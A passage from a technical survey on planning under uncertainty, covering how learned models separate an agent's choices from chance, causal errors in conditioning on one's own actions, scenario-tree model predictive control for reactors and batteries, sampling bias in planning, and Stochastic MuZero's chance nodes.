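| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 92.0% | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 96.0% | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 99.0% | 66.5 | 2.1 |
| Plain imitation | 95.3% | 51.7 | 4.6 |

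On the driving benchmarks, SPLT clearly beat Trajectory Transformer but not every alternative. Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions without planning, did better than SPLT on NoCrash. The tuned Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than SPLT on the Leaderboard, although finding a good target return took trial and error that would be risky on a real road. With only three training runs per method, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On standard locomotion tasks, where little is random, SPLT averaged 72.9, below Trajectory Transformer's 78.9.

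### What separation leaves undecided

The version of SPLT that assumes the best-case world crashed in 31% of runs, even though it has the same two latents as the original. Separating choices from chance lets a planner treat the two differently, but the designer still has to decide how the planner should treat each.

Dichotomy of Control averages over chance outcomes, while SPLT assumes the worst one, so SPLT may reject a gamble that is very likely to win. The braking problem can't show which rule is better, because both favor caution when there is a 50% risk of losing 100. Replanning makes SPLT less cautious than its formula suggests, because once the leader has sped up, the worst outcome the model predicts is no longer one where the leader brakes.

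SPLT's worst case covers only the futures that its world latent has learned to represent. A rare hazard may not be among these 16 futures. A mild but very unlikely hazard can also determine the plan, because SPLT takes the minimum over futures without weighting them by probability.

Yang and colleagues also object that nothing in SPLT keeps luck out of the policy latent. Both encoders read the whole trajectory, so the policy latent can record that the leader sped up. The planner limits the harm by pairing every policy with every world. If one policy latent means "keep accelerating because the road will clear", the planner still simulates it behind a braking leader and predicts a crash.

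### An agent's own actions are not evidence

A model can also make false predictions when the agent isn't aiming for a high return. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include this knowledge.

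The model perfectly predicts what the expert will find, since the box the expert opens always contains the prize. Suppose an agent uses the model to choose its own actions. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. If the program then treats this choice as one more observation of the expert, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

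The agent's choice should instead count as an intervention, an action imposed from outside that says nothing about its usual causes. Judea Pearl's notation for this is $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

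The intervention drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if $\theta$ were true. The agent can still learn from the result of its action.

Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show how much this factor matters. The best machine pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A losing play should divide the odds that the machine is the best by three. But an agent that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In two of three sample runs, such an agent settled on a wrong machine, and one of these runs paid out only 5 times in 20 plays. When the agent treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

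The error with the boxes differs from counting on luck. In the original gamble, nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the recordings and an intervention both give a 20% chance of winning. A planner still goes wrong there if it chooses the win along with the action. With the boxes, the error arises before the planner chooses a favorable outcome, and it needn't be optimistic. If the recorded expert had always opened the frog's box, the agent would be just as certain of finding a frog.

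Fixing one error therefore doesn't fix the other. In the box recordings, opening a box always yields the prize, so the label "open box 1" satisfies both of Dichotomy of Control's constraints and gets a predicted success rate of 100%. The consistency theorem doesn't apply, because the recorded odds differ from the odds the agent faces. Both errors can also occur together, because conditioning on a goal can give false information about both hidden facts and future luck.

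More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they all leave out the hidden fact that the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training while an expert who knows that fact shows what the right action would have been. With recordings alone, the designer has to make assumptions about what the expert knew. The problem disappears if the agent can observe the same facts as the expert.

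### Other drivers respond to the car

On a road, the hidden facts include other drivers' intentions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trained a model to predict what other drivers will do given one car's future path. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that such predictions are dangerous when a planner uses them to choose its own car's path. In recordings, drivers often speed up because they see another driver yielding. A model that treats a planned acceleration as an observed one therefore infers that the other driver will yield.

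In one simulation, two cars approach a crossing, each 15 metres away. A human drives one at 8 metres per second. The other is a robot car going 5 metres per second that plans to accelerate hard. Conditioning on the robot's plan predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in simulation, the human sometimes didn't yield. When the human did yield, they braked much later than predicted, because they could react only to what the robot had already done.

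The same mistake can make a model look more accurate. Tang and colleagues examined Trajectron++, a driving model that receives a car's next six seconds of motion. The last four seconds influenced its predictions of what others would do in the first two. The model scored 13.4% better on a likelihood-based accuracy measure than one that wasn't given the car's planned motion. After the researchers blocked the connection that let later motion affect earlier predictions, the improvement was only 4.8%, so a benchmark that used only this measure would rank the flawed model higher.

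A planner that treats other drivers as ordinary noise, predicting their movements first and then planning around them, assumes that nobody will make room for it and may wait indefinitely to merge. In the notation $x' = f(x, u, w)$, the other drivers' behavior belongs in $w$, but its probabilities depend on the planner's action $u$. For each possible action, the planner should average over the drivers' responses instead of assuming it can choose one.

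*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples many paths for its own car, groups similar ones and generates several responses from other drivers for each group. It generates the responses step by step, so each step depends only on what the car has done so far in the simulation. The planner weights the responses by probability and adds a penalty for the risk of collision.

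The researchers compared it with simpler versions in 20 simulated runs per situation, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Lane merges completed | Collisions on a slip road | Collisions turning left | Deadlocks turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Responses to its previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
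| Only the likeliest response to each path | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several responses, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Ignoring the car's influence on others made it hesitant but not safe. The versions that only partly accounted for this influence merged more often, but they had more collisions on the slip road because they overestimated how often others would yield. The collision counts are small, and one collision in 20 runs is a rate of 5%.

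*INTERACT* (2026) feeds the car's planned steps into SMART, the traffic model that Mustafa and colleagues also use, without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, in which a program learns to predict all the cars together and then imposes the plan on one of them. Generating responses step by step keeps later actions from influencing earlier predictions, but it doesn't account for reasons missing from the data. For example, if recorded drivers pulled out after another driver waved them on, and the sensors missed the wave, the model can still learn that pulling out makes others yield.

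### Finding the agent's actions in video

Researchers working on world models have recently faced the same separation problem with even less information, because most video has no record of actions. They therefore train latent action models, in which one network compares two successive frames and produces a latent $z$, and another predicts the later frame from $z$ and the earlier frames. They hope $z$ will represent the action, but anything that changed between the frames can end up in it.

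*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on a large collection of online videos. Some latents represented a person walking into the scene, and the researchers could transfer this event to a different video. They acknowledge that a world with chance calls for separate variables for actions and noise. Their model has a single latent variable and limits how much information it can hold. Like the Kullback–Leibler penalty, this limit doesn't control what kind of information the variable holds.

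Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyze a simplified, linear latent action model. They prove that, when changes don't depend on the current frame, the latent captures whatever varies most. In simulations where other agents' effects were half as large as the main agent's, the latent represented the main agent's actions first. When those effects were twice as large, it represented the other agents first, and no latent size excluded them.

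Expert recordings make the separation harder. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, a model can predict the change from the earlier frame alone, so $z$ need not encode the action. Varied or even clumsy behavior is more informative. In the simulations, labeling the true action in just 1% of the data fixed the problem, even when other agents had the larger effect.

Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a latent has captured only the action. *CLAW* (2026) tests this by moving latents between scenes that share the same true action and checking whether they have the same effect. But a good score can be misleading. A version without the method's adversarial training scored better in three environments, but only because its predictions barely used the latent.

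An agent that can experiment can separate the effects of its choices from chance more directly. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) compares what happens when the agent acts with what happens when it does nothing. For example, a lamp may occasionally flicker by itself, but it changes far more often when the agent presses the switch.

Garrido and colleagues use a small amount of known action data differently, to train a controller that translates a robot's real actions into latents. Their planner performed nearly as well as models trained entirely on labeled actions. Because it searches over real actions, it can't select a latent that makes somebody walk into the room. But the model then predicts only one future for each action, as in certainty equivalence, so the planner can't prepare for the chance that somebody will walk in.

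## Scenario trees in stochastic model predictive control

Engineers know in advance which variables a chemical plant's controller can set, such as valve positions and coolant temperatures, and which it cannot, such as the purity of the raw material and the speed of the reaction. They can therefore write the division between actions and disturbances into the planning problem instead of training a network to find it. Stochastic model predictive control (MPC) does this by including the disturbances in its model.

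### Making possible futures share a decision

The planner starts from a list of scenarios. Each is a possible sequence of disturbances with a probability $p_i$. The planner gives every scenario its own copy of the states and inputs, then minimizes the average cost

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_i p_i \sum_k \ell(x^i_{k+1}, u^i_k)$$

subject to these conditions at every step $k$:

$$x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k, w^i_k) \qquad\qquad g(x^i_{k+1}, u^i_k) \le 0$$

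$$u^i_k = u^j_k \;\text{ if scenarios } i \text{ and } j \text{ have given the same observations up to step } k$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $g$ expresses limits such as a maximum temperature. The disturbances $w^i_k$ are fixed numbers that the search can't change, which rules out joint optimization. The last condition is the non-anticipativity constraint. Without it, the problem would split into one problem per scenario, as in hindsight optimization.

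The scenarios form a tree that branches wherever an observation distinguishes them. *Potential and Limitations of Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Lucia and Engell, 2015) notes that the tree gives the best possible plan for its horizon if the disturbance has only a few possible values. Otherwise, the tree is an approximation.

The constraint gives the right values in the earlier two-door problem, where the agent either takes a safe reward of 1 or pays 0.1 to enter a hall and open one door, hoping for a prize of 2. The two scenarios are "prize on the left" and "prize on the right", each with probability 0.5. When the agent decides whether to enter, it has observed nothing, so this decision must be the same in both scenarios. If the hall has no sign, the agent still knows nothing when it chooses a door, so that choice must be the same too. Opening the left door in both scenarios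 is worth

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

and the right door is worth the same. The planner takes the safe reward.

If a sign in the hall shows where the prize is, the two scenarios give different observations before the second decision. The agent can then open the left door in one and the right door in the other, which is worth

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.9$$

and the planner enters the hall. It also puts a price on the sign. If reading it cost extra, the agent should pay up to 0.9, because above that price the safe reward is better. But then the point at which the scenarios separate depends on whether the agent reads the sign, so the planner has to compare two different trees.

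The constraint limits what a decision can depend on, but not how the planner combines the costs of different scenarios. If the planner minimizes the largest cost instead of the average, it does worst-case planning on the same tree.

### Planning to react later

Many controllers use something simpler than a tree. They may replace the disturbance with its mean, or look for one open-loop plan that works for every disturbance. Another option is an affine rule, which adjusts each input in proportion to past disturbances:

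$$u_k = v_k + \sum_{j<k} M_{kj}\, w_j$$

The planner chooses the numbers $v_k$ and $M_{kj}$ in advance, and the disturbances determine the rest as they occur. The table shows each design's predictions for the hall.

| Design | How later inputs can respond | Hall without a sign | Hall with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the disturbance with its mean | not at all | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One open-loop plan for all disturbances | not at all | 0.9 | 0.9 |
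| Scenario tree | in any way, once observations differ | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Affine rule | in proportion to past disturbances | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the first design, the average prize behind each door is 1. The affine rule works here because the agent can number the doors and open the one whose number is on the sign.

When there is a sign in the hall, the first two designs make the opposite mistake from a hindsight planner. They ignore information that the agent will have, so they value the hall at 0.9 and take the safe reward. Replanning doesn't help, because the agent never enters the hall to see the sign.

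Early worst-case controllers planned in open loop, looking for a single sequence of inputs that would keep a machine within its limits under every allowed disturbance. Such a planner can fail to find a safe plan even when the machine is easy to control. Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank within 2 cm of a target level. At each step it can add or remove any amount of water, and then a disturbance raises or lowers the level by 1 cm. A controller that measures the level and corrects it at every step keeps it within 1 cm of the target. But no fixed sequence of inputs is safe for three steps, because three disturbances can raise or lower the level by a total of 3 cm. The possible levels then span 6 cm, and the permitted range is only 4 cm wide.

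*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) addressed this by including the controller's later reactions in the optimization. It reports that this improved performance and eliminated the cases where no plan seemed to exist. *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) explains that the method assigns a separate sequence of inputs to each extreme sequence of disturbances, then adds a non-anticipativity constraint, which the paper calls a "causality constraint". If the model is linear and the cost is convex, a plan that handles the extremes can also handle everything between them. The tank needs only eight sequences for three steps, but this number doubles with every further step.

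Affine rules avoid this growth because the number of coefficients rises only with the square of the horizon. For linear systems with convex costs and limits, the problem is also convex, so a standard solver can find the best affine rule. In the tank, the rule "remove whatever the last disturbance added" is perfect. But an affine rule can't represent a threshold, such as leaving the cooling off until the temperature passes 80 °C. Lucia and Engell point out that affine rules can fall short of the best plan even in linear systems, if states or inputs have limits.

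Tube-based MPC plans one path for the undisturbed system and adds a second controller that keeps the real system within a tube around that path. For simple systems, this takes no more computing than standard MPC and can guarantee that the system stays within its limits. For nonlinear systems, the necessary tube is hard to find, and the method doesn't optimize average performance.

### Accepting a small risk

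A plan that must work under every disturbance can be expensive if the worst ones are very unlikely. Chance constraints allow the planner to break a limit with some small probability $\epsilon$:

$$P\big(g(x_{k+1}, u_k) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

Suppose each disturbance is equally likely to raise or lower the tank's level. If the planner leaves the inputs at zero for three steps, the level goes out of range only when all three disturbances have the same sign, which has probability 1/4. This plan satisfies a chance constraint with $\epsilon = 0.25$ but violates one with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

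However, chance constraints don't replace feedback. If the planner doesn't account for later corrections, the predicted uncertainty grows at every step. With the inputs at zero, the water has a 34% chance of being out of range at the tenth step. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with State Estimation* (2017) describes the same problem in a simulated chemical reactor, where the predicted spread became so large that the controller was too cautious or had no feasible plan. The paper proposes stopping the predicted spread from growing after a set number of steps.

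For complicated systems, the planner usually can't calculate the exact probability that a plan will break a limit. *Stochastic NMPC of Uncertain Batch Polymerization Reactor* (Rostampour, Mohajerin and Keviczky, 2015) replaces the chance constraints with a sample-based approximation. Detecting small risks takes many samples. If a plan breaks a limit 3% of the time, there is a 5% chance that 100 sampled futures contain no violation.

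If $\epsilon$ allows a 1% risk of violation at each of 20 steps, the risk over the whole plan can be as high as 20%. The constraint also ignores how severe a violation is, so exceeding a temperature limit by one degree counts the same as exceeding it by enough to cause an explosion. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the cost over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%.

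### Running a reactor close to its limits

In *Handling uncertainty in economic nonlinear model predictive control*, Lucia, Andersson and colleagues (2014) compared several of these designs on a simulated industrial reactor, using a model from the chemical company BASF. The reactor turns a liquid monomer into a polymer, and the reaction gives off a lot of heat. The controller sets the rate at which monomer flows in and the temperatures of two coolant streams. It has to produce 20,680 kg of polymer as quickly as possible while keeping the reactor within 2 °C of 90 °C. For safety, it must also ensure that if the cooling failed completely, the heat from the remaining monomer would not take the reactor above 109 °C.

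The heat the reaction releases and its speed are both uncertain, and each can differ from its expected value by up to 30%. They stay constant during a batch, but their values aren't available to the controller. The scenario tree uses a low, an expected and a high value for each, which makes nine scenarios. The controller replans every 50 seconds and plans 20 steps ahead, or about 17 minutes. All nine scenarios share the first input, and after that each has its own inputs.

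Uncertainty matters here because the reactor runs fastest at the edge of its limits, where there is little room for model error. With a perfect model, aiming for speed instead of the middle of the temperature range shortened the batch by about 7.5%.

Standard MPC planned with the expected values and aimed for 90 °C. It broke the limits when the reaction produced more heat than expected, and correcting its target for past errors reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. Planning with the highest values of both properties kept every batch within the limits but made the controller far too cautious. When the reaction was at its weakest, the batch took 5.11 hours, compared with 2.68 hours for the scenario tree.

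The table shows results for the designs that stayed within the limits in all nine cases. Computation times are for a single round of planning.

| Design | Average batch | Average computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MPC, assuming the highest values | 3.35 h | 0.06 s | 0.18 s |
| One open-loop plan for all nine scenarios | 2.63 h | 1.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Affine rule, same at every step | 2.34 h | 13.9 s | 128 s |
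| Affine rule, different at each step | 2.29 h | 45.4 s | 183 s |
| Scenario tree | 2.10 h | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

The fairest comparison is between the open-loop plan and the tree, because both minimized the same average cost over the same nine scenarios and differed only in which inputs had to be equal. The open-loop plan took 25% longer because its inputs had to be safe for the hottest reaction over the whole 17 minutes, while the tree's inputs had to be so only for the first 50 seconds.

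The gap between the tree and standard MPC is partly due to their different objectives, because standard MPC was still set to keep the temperature near 90 °C. The affine rules were also at a slight disadvantage because they responded to the state instead of past disturbances and minimized the cost of the expected scenario only. Including all nine scenarios improved the rules slightly, but they remained slower than the tree in every case. Computing them could also take longer than the 50 seconds available for planning. The tree had 540 inputs to choose and the open-loop plan had 60, but both needed about the same computing time.

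The simulated batches used the same nine combinations of values as the tree, so they don't test the values in between. In a nonlinear system, a plan that is safe at the extremes may still break a limit at a value between them. Lucia and colleagues argue that the extremes are usually the worst cases. To guarantee that a plan stays within the limits, engineers can calculate every state the system could reach.

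The tree also treats the scenario as known after one step. It isn't, because 50 seconds later the controller builds a new tree with the same nine possibilities. Lucia and Engell acknowledge that this could leave the controller with no feasible plan, though they tried quite a number of examples and never saw it happen. The assumption is a mild form of hindsight. In the hall without a sign, a tree that branched before the agent chose a door would predict 1.9. The assumption does less harm in the reactor because the controller measures the temperature and can correct the feed before a small error becomes serious.

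A scenario tree doesn't help with every task. Lucia and Engell simulated another reactor, in which the controller had to hold a product's concentration at a target while one property of the reaction was uncertain by 10%. Standard MPC did better than the tree when this property was at or above its expected value, and worse when it was below. The tree's total penalty over the three cases was about 10% lower. But once both controllers corrected their targets for past errors, they did not differ significantly. The tree helped again when Lucia and Engell added a temperature limit that made the target unreachable in one case. Standard MPC broke the limit to reach the target, while the tree got as close as the limit allowed.

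### Keeping the tree small

If a disturbance has three possible values at each step, a tree that branches for two steps has 3² = 9 scenarios, and one that branches for ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With two such disturbances, each step has nine combinations, so ten steps give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, scenarios.

The usual remedy is to stop branching after the first step or two and assume that the disturbance stays constant from then on. This is acceptable because the controller will recalculate all the later inputs anyway. In the BASF reactor, branching for longer made little difference to performance. *Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Scenario Reduction* instead keeps only the expected scenario and the worst scenario for each limit, so a system with five limits would need at most six scenarios.

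When the scenarios come from a forecast, a program can draw many possible futures and merge or discard them until only a few remain. Standard methods try to keep the small set as similar as possible to the full one. In *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning*, Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues (2026) object that similarity isn't the real aim, because two similar price forecasts can call for opposite actions and two very different ones may call for the same action.

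Pavirani and colleagues trained a network to build scenario trees for a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. At each step, the program draws sample forecasts of the next six prices, and the network assigns each forecast to one of six branches. The program averages the forecasts in each branch, so they share a decision. A standard solver then plans on the tree, with an extra penalty for the worst outcomes, and the battery carries out the first action. The network's reward is the resulting profit.

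The researchers trained the network with 10 forecasts per step and tested it on 200 new simulated price histories with up to 300 forecasts. The table shows the average profit.

| How the planner uses the forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 300 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 1,434 | 1,630 | 1,638 |
| Repeatedly drop the least representative | 1,315 | 1,622 | 1,644 |
| Repeatedly add the most representative | 1,295 | 1,460 | 1,467 |
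| Assign to branches at random | 1,301 | 1,551 | 1,624 |
| Average them all, no tree | 1,235 | 1,592 | 1,615 |

The learned tree earned 16% more than the plain average with 10 forecasts, but the difference almost disappeared with 300. The tree's advantage lasted longer in the worst 10% of price histories, where it earned 524 against 278 for the plain average with 10 forecasts, and 678 against 585 with 300. It used only about two of its six branches on average, so most of its trees were close to a single forecast.

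The test conditions favored the plain average. For any fixed schedule of buying and selling, the average profit depends only on the average prices, so a good average forecast contains most of what the planner needs. The forecasts also came from the same process as the simulated prices, which real forecasts never do. Pavirani and colleagues expect trees to matter more in nonlinear problems and with imperfect forecasts, but they haven't tested either.

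A controller that knew the coming prices earned 3,702, more than twice as much as any other controller. A hindsight planner would predict roughly this amount.

Robots need small trees because they have to replan very quickly. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* considers a car approaching a pedestrian who may or may not cross the road. The car's plan begins with one shared section, then splits into a branch for each case. Both branches must be safe, however unlikely the pedestrian is to cross. But the objective weights each branch by its probability, so if crossing is unlikely, the car slows down only enough to be able to stop later. A plan that assumed the pedestrian would cross would brake much harder.

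To save time, the algorithm optimizes the branches in parallel while requiring them to share the same opening section. Like the reactor's tree, this one branches only once, and the planner assumes no uncertainty remains after that. If the pedestrian still hasn't decided by then, the plan has relied on information the car doesn't have. The paper's method for longer tasks treats looking as an action, so the plan branches where the robot makes an observation. Both versions suit problems with a moderate number of possibilities, but ten pedestrians who may each cross or not already give 1,024 combinations.

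### Luck in the sampled futures

A planner can have the right probabilities and obey non-anticipativity, and still predict better results than it will get. This happens when it chooses a plan using a limited number of sampled futures, a method called sample average approximation. The planner picks the plan with the best average over the sample, and some plans do well in the sample by luck. For a sample of $N$ futures,

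$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_u \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(u, w_i)\right] \;\ge\; \max_u\, \mathbb{E}_w\,[\,r(u, w)\,]$$

The left side is the planner's average prediction, and the right side is the most that any plan can really earn on average.

Suppose the planner samples ten futures for the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3. The gamble looks better than the safe reward if it wins in four or more of them, which happens 12% of the time. The planner then gambles and predicts a reward of at least 1.2, although the gamble is worth 0.6 on average. Over many repetitions, it predicts an average reward of 1.04 but receives 0.95. With 100 futures, it chooses the gamble less than once in a thousand times.

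The error grows with the number of plans the planner compares. Suppose it can choose among 100 separate gambles, all with the same odds. With ten sampled futures, there is a 96% chance that at least one gamble wins in five or more of them. The planner would choose that gamble and predict at least 1.5.

In a scenario tree, sampling can also make an irrelevant observation look informative. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem notices the weather, which has nothing to do with the prize, before it chooses a door. The planner samples one rainy future and one sunny one. Because the tree branches on the weather, the planner can pick the winning door in each branch, and it predicts 1.9 for the hall without a sign. If it samples ten rainy and ten sunny futures, one door will usually have won more often in each kind of weather, so the average prediction is still too high, at 1.15. With 100 of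 each, it falls to 0.98, close to the true value of 0.9. A tree with many branches has few samples in each, so it needs many more samples overall to avoid this error.

The error from planning on a finite sample of futures shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the errors from joint optimization or hindsight. An engineer can also measure it by keeping the plan fixed and scoring that plan on futures the planner didn't use. New futures rarely match a branch of the tree exactly, so for MPC the test has to run the whole controller in simulation and let it replan at each step. Pavirani and colleagues ran this test on their 200 new price histories.

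The average prediction is at or above the best achievable value. The score on new futures is correct on average for the plan tested, so its average is at or below that value. In the example with one gamble, the two averages are 1.04 and 0.95, and the best value is 1. If the averages are far apart, the planner needs more samples. But if an engineer tests many plans on the same new futures and keeps the one that scores best, those futures have become part of the search, and that plan's score is again too high.

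## Stochastic MuZero and search trees with chance nodes

A scenario tree lists its possible futures before the planner compares any plans. Game-playing programs usually grow a tree as they search, returning most often to the branches that look best. This works well for choosing moves, but a program that explores dice rolls the same way will mostly examine lucky rolls. Stochastic MuZero, published in 2022, learns a model of a game of chance and searches it without favoring lucky outcomes.

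### One next state for each move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its predecessor, MuZero, which plans with a learned model instead of the rules. One network turns the program's observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions look promising. A third predicts the reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state:

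$$s^{k+1},\, r^k = g(s^k, a^k)$$

MuZero uses these networks in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, which is the action's estimated value plus a bonus if the search has rarely tried it. When the simulation reaches a state that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, predicts its value and updates the average values along the path.

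The function $g$ has no disturbance in it, so each action leads to exactly one next state. This suits chess and Go but not 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid and merges equal ones. After every move, a new tile appears on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). With ten empty cells there are 20 possible next boards, and MuZero has to represent them all with one hidden state. The best next move often depends on where the tile landed, but the tree has no separate branches for planning different moves.

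A model like this can still handle the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3 if it learns the average reward of each action, because it then values the gamble at 0.6. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a model can fail when later actions depend on chance outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent can stay home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns 0. An agent that looks before it acts averages 0.5 in the forest, so it should stay home.

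Suppose the recorded agent usually hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. A model that receives only the actions learns that "visit the forest, then hug" earns close to 1, so the planner chooses to visit the forest. This prediction is too high because a hug in the recorded data usually meant the bear was a teddy, and planning to hug doesn't make a teddy more likely. Treating the hug as an intervention lowers the prediction to 0.25, the average reward for hugging whichever bear appears. But this underestimates the value of visiting the forest, because the agent will see the bear before deciding what to do. Rezende and colleagues class MuZero among the models with this problem.

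### The position before the dice roll

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) divides each step into the agent's move and the random event that follows. The position between the two is called the afterstate. In 2048, it is the board after the slide but before the new tile appears. In backgammon, it is the board after one player has moved but before the other rolls the dice.

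Stochastic MuZero replaces MuZero's single transition with three functions:

$$as = \phi(s, a) \qquad\quad \sigma,\, Q = \psi(as) \qquad\quad s',\, r = g(as, c)$$

The first function predicts the afterstate $as$ from the state and action. The second predicts the afterstate's value $Q$ and a probability distribution $\sigma$ over chance codes. A chance code $c$ labels the random outcome, so it serves as the disturbance $w$. The third function predicts the next state and reward from the afterstate and one chance code.

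The program learns the codes during training. An encoder network takes the next observation and assigns it one of 32 codes, and $\psi$ learns to predict each code's probability. During planning the next observation isn't available, so the program draws a code from the predicted distribution $\sigma$ instead. Thirty-two codes are enough for 2048, where a board with only one tile left after a move has 15 empty cells and therefore 30 possible results.

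In a post about the work, Schrittwieser (2022) reports that the program used 21 codes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, where nothing is random.

### Choosing at one node and sampling at the next

The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the program draws a code. If the program could examine every branch, it would calculate their values with the rules of expectimax search. Leaving out discounting, these are

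$$V(s) = \max_a\, Q(\phi(s,a)) \qquad\qquad Q(as) = \sum_c \sigma(c \mid as)\,\big[\,r_c + V(s'_c)\,\big]$$

where $r_c$ and $s'_c$ are the reward and next state that follow code $c$.

Stochastic MuZero only approximates these rules. According to *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), both kinds of node use the same backup rule, which averages the results of all the simulations that passed through:

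$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{sum of simulated returns}}{\text{number of visits}}$$

The two kinds of node differ only in how the program picks the next branch. At a decision node, it takes the action with the highest score, so the best action gets most of the visits and the node's average value moves toward the maximum. At a chance node, it draws a code at random from $\sigma$, so the node's average value moves toward the expected value.

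In the safe-or-gamble example, sampling gives the gamble a value close to 0.6. If a programmer forgets the separate rule for chance nodes, the search picks between "win" and "lose" as if they were actions. With the pseudocode's exploration settings and rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, about 91 of the first 100 visits to that node go to the win. The gamble's estimated value is 2.7 after those 100 visits and 2.9 after 1,600. The model still contains the correct probability of 0.2, but the search uses it only in the exploration bonus. That bonus matters less as visits accumulate, so more search brings the planner closer to joint optimization.

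### Chess with the opponent as part of the environment

An earlier program made this selection rule a setting. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, also search over actions and learned codes. They obtain the codes by vector quantization, which replaces a network's output with the nearest entry in a learned list and uses the entry's position in the list as the code. Where the environment responds, the search picks the code $k$ with the highest

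$$\hat{Q}(s,k) + P(k \mid s)\,U(s,k)$$

Here $P$ is the code's predicted probability and $U$ is an exploration term that shrinks as the search visits the code more often. The designer chooses $\hat{Q}$ based on how they expect the environment to behave, and different choices produce all three basic planning rules.

| Assumed environment | $\hat{Q}$ | Gamble's score with enough search | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
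| Neutral | 0 | 0.6 | safe |
| Cooperative | $Q$ | approaches 3 | gamble |
| Adversarial | $-Q$ | approaches 0 | safe |

In the neutral setting, the search visits codes in proportion to their probabilities, which gives the expected value without random draws. The cooperative setting optimizes actions and codes jointly, which makes sense only if whoever controls the codes is trying to help.

Ozair and colleagues trained the method on about 3.5 million human chess games and then tested it on chess. They treated the opponent as part of the environment, so the program planned over its own moves and over codes for whatever happened in between. They compared it with two versions of MuZero, one that planned over both players' moves and one that received only its own. Each program played 200 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to a reduced strength.

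The version of MuZero that received only its own moves did far worse than the two-player version, and more simulations made it weaker. Ozair and colleagues explain that its model didn't account for uncertainty about the opponent's moves. The bear example suggests how this could happen. In recorded games, a player can take an undefended queen only after the opponent has blundered by leaving it undefended, so a model that receives only one side's moves can treat a planned capture as evidence that the opponent will blunder. More simulations give the program more chances to find such plans.

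The program with codes played as well as two-player MuZero with the adversarial setting but was weaker with the neutral setting, where more simulations didn't seem to help. The neutral search averaged over the replies of human players of many strengths, while the real opponent was Stockfish, whose replies could be very different.

### Results in 2048, backgammon and Go

Stochastic MuZero uses the neutral approach, because the tiles and dice rolls don't depend on what would help or hurt the player. The table compares its average score in 2048, as Guei reports it, with those of two programs that plan with the true rules.

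| Program | Model used for planning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero | learned, with chance codes | about 510,000 |
| Jaśkowski's program | true rules | 609,104 |
| Guei's program | true rules | 625,377 |

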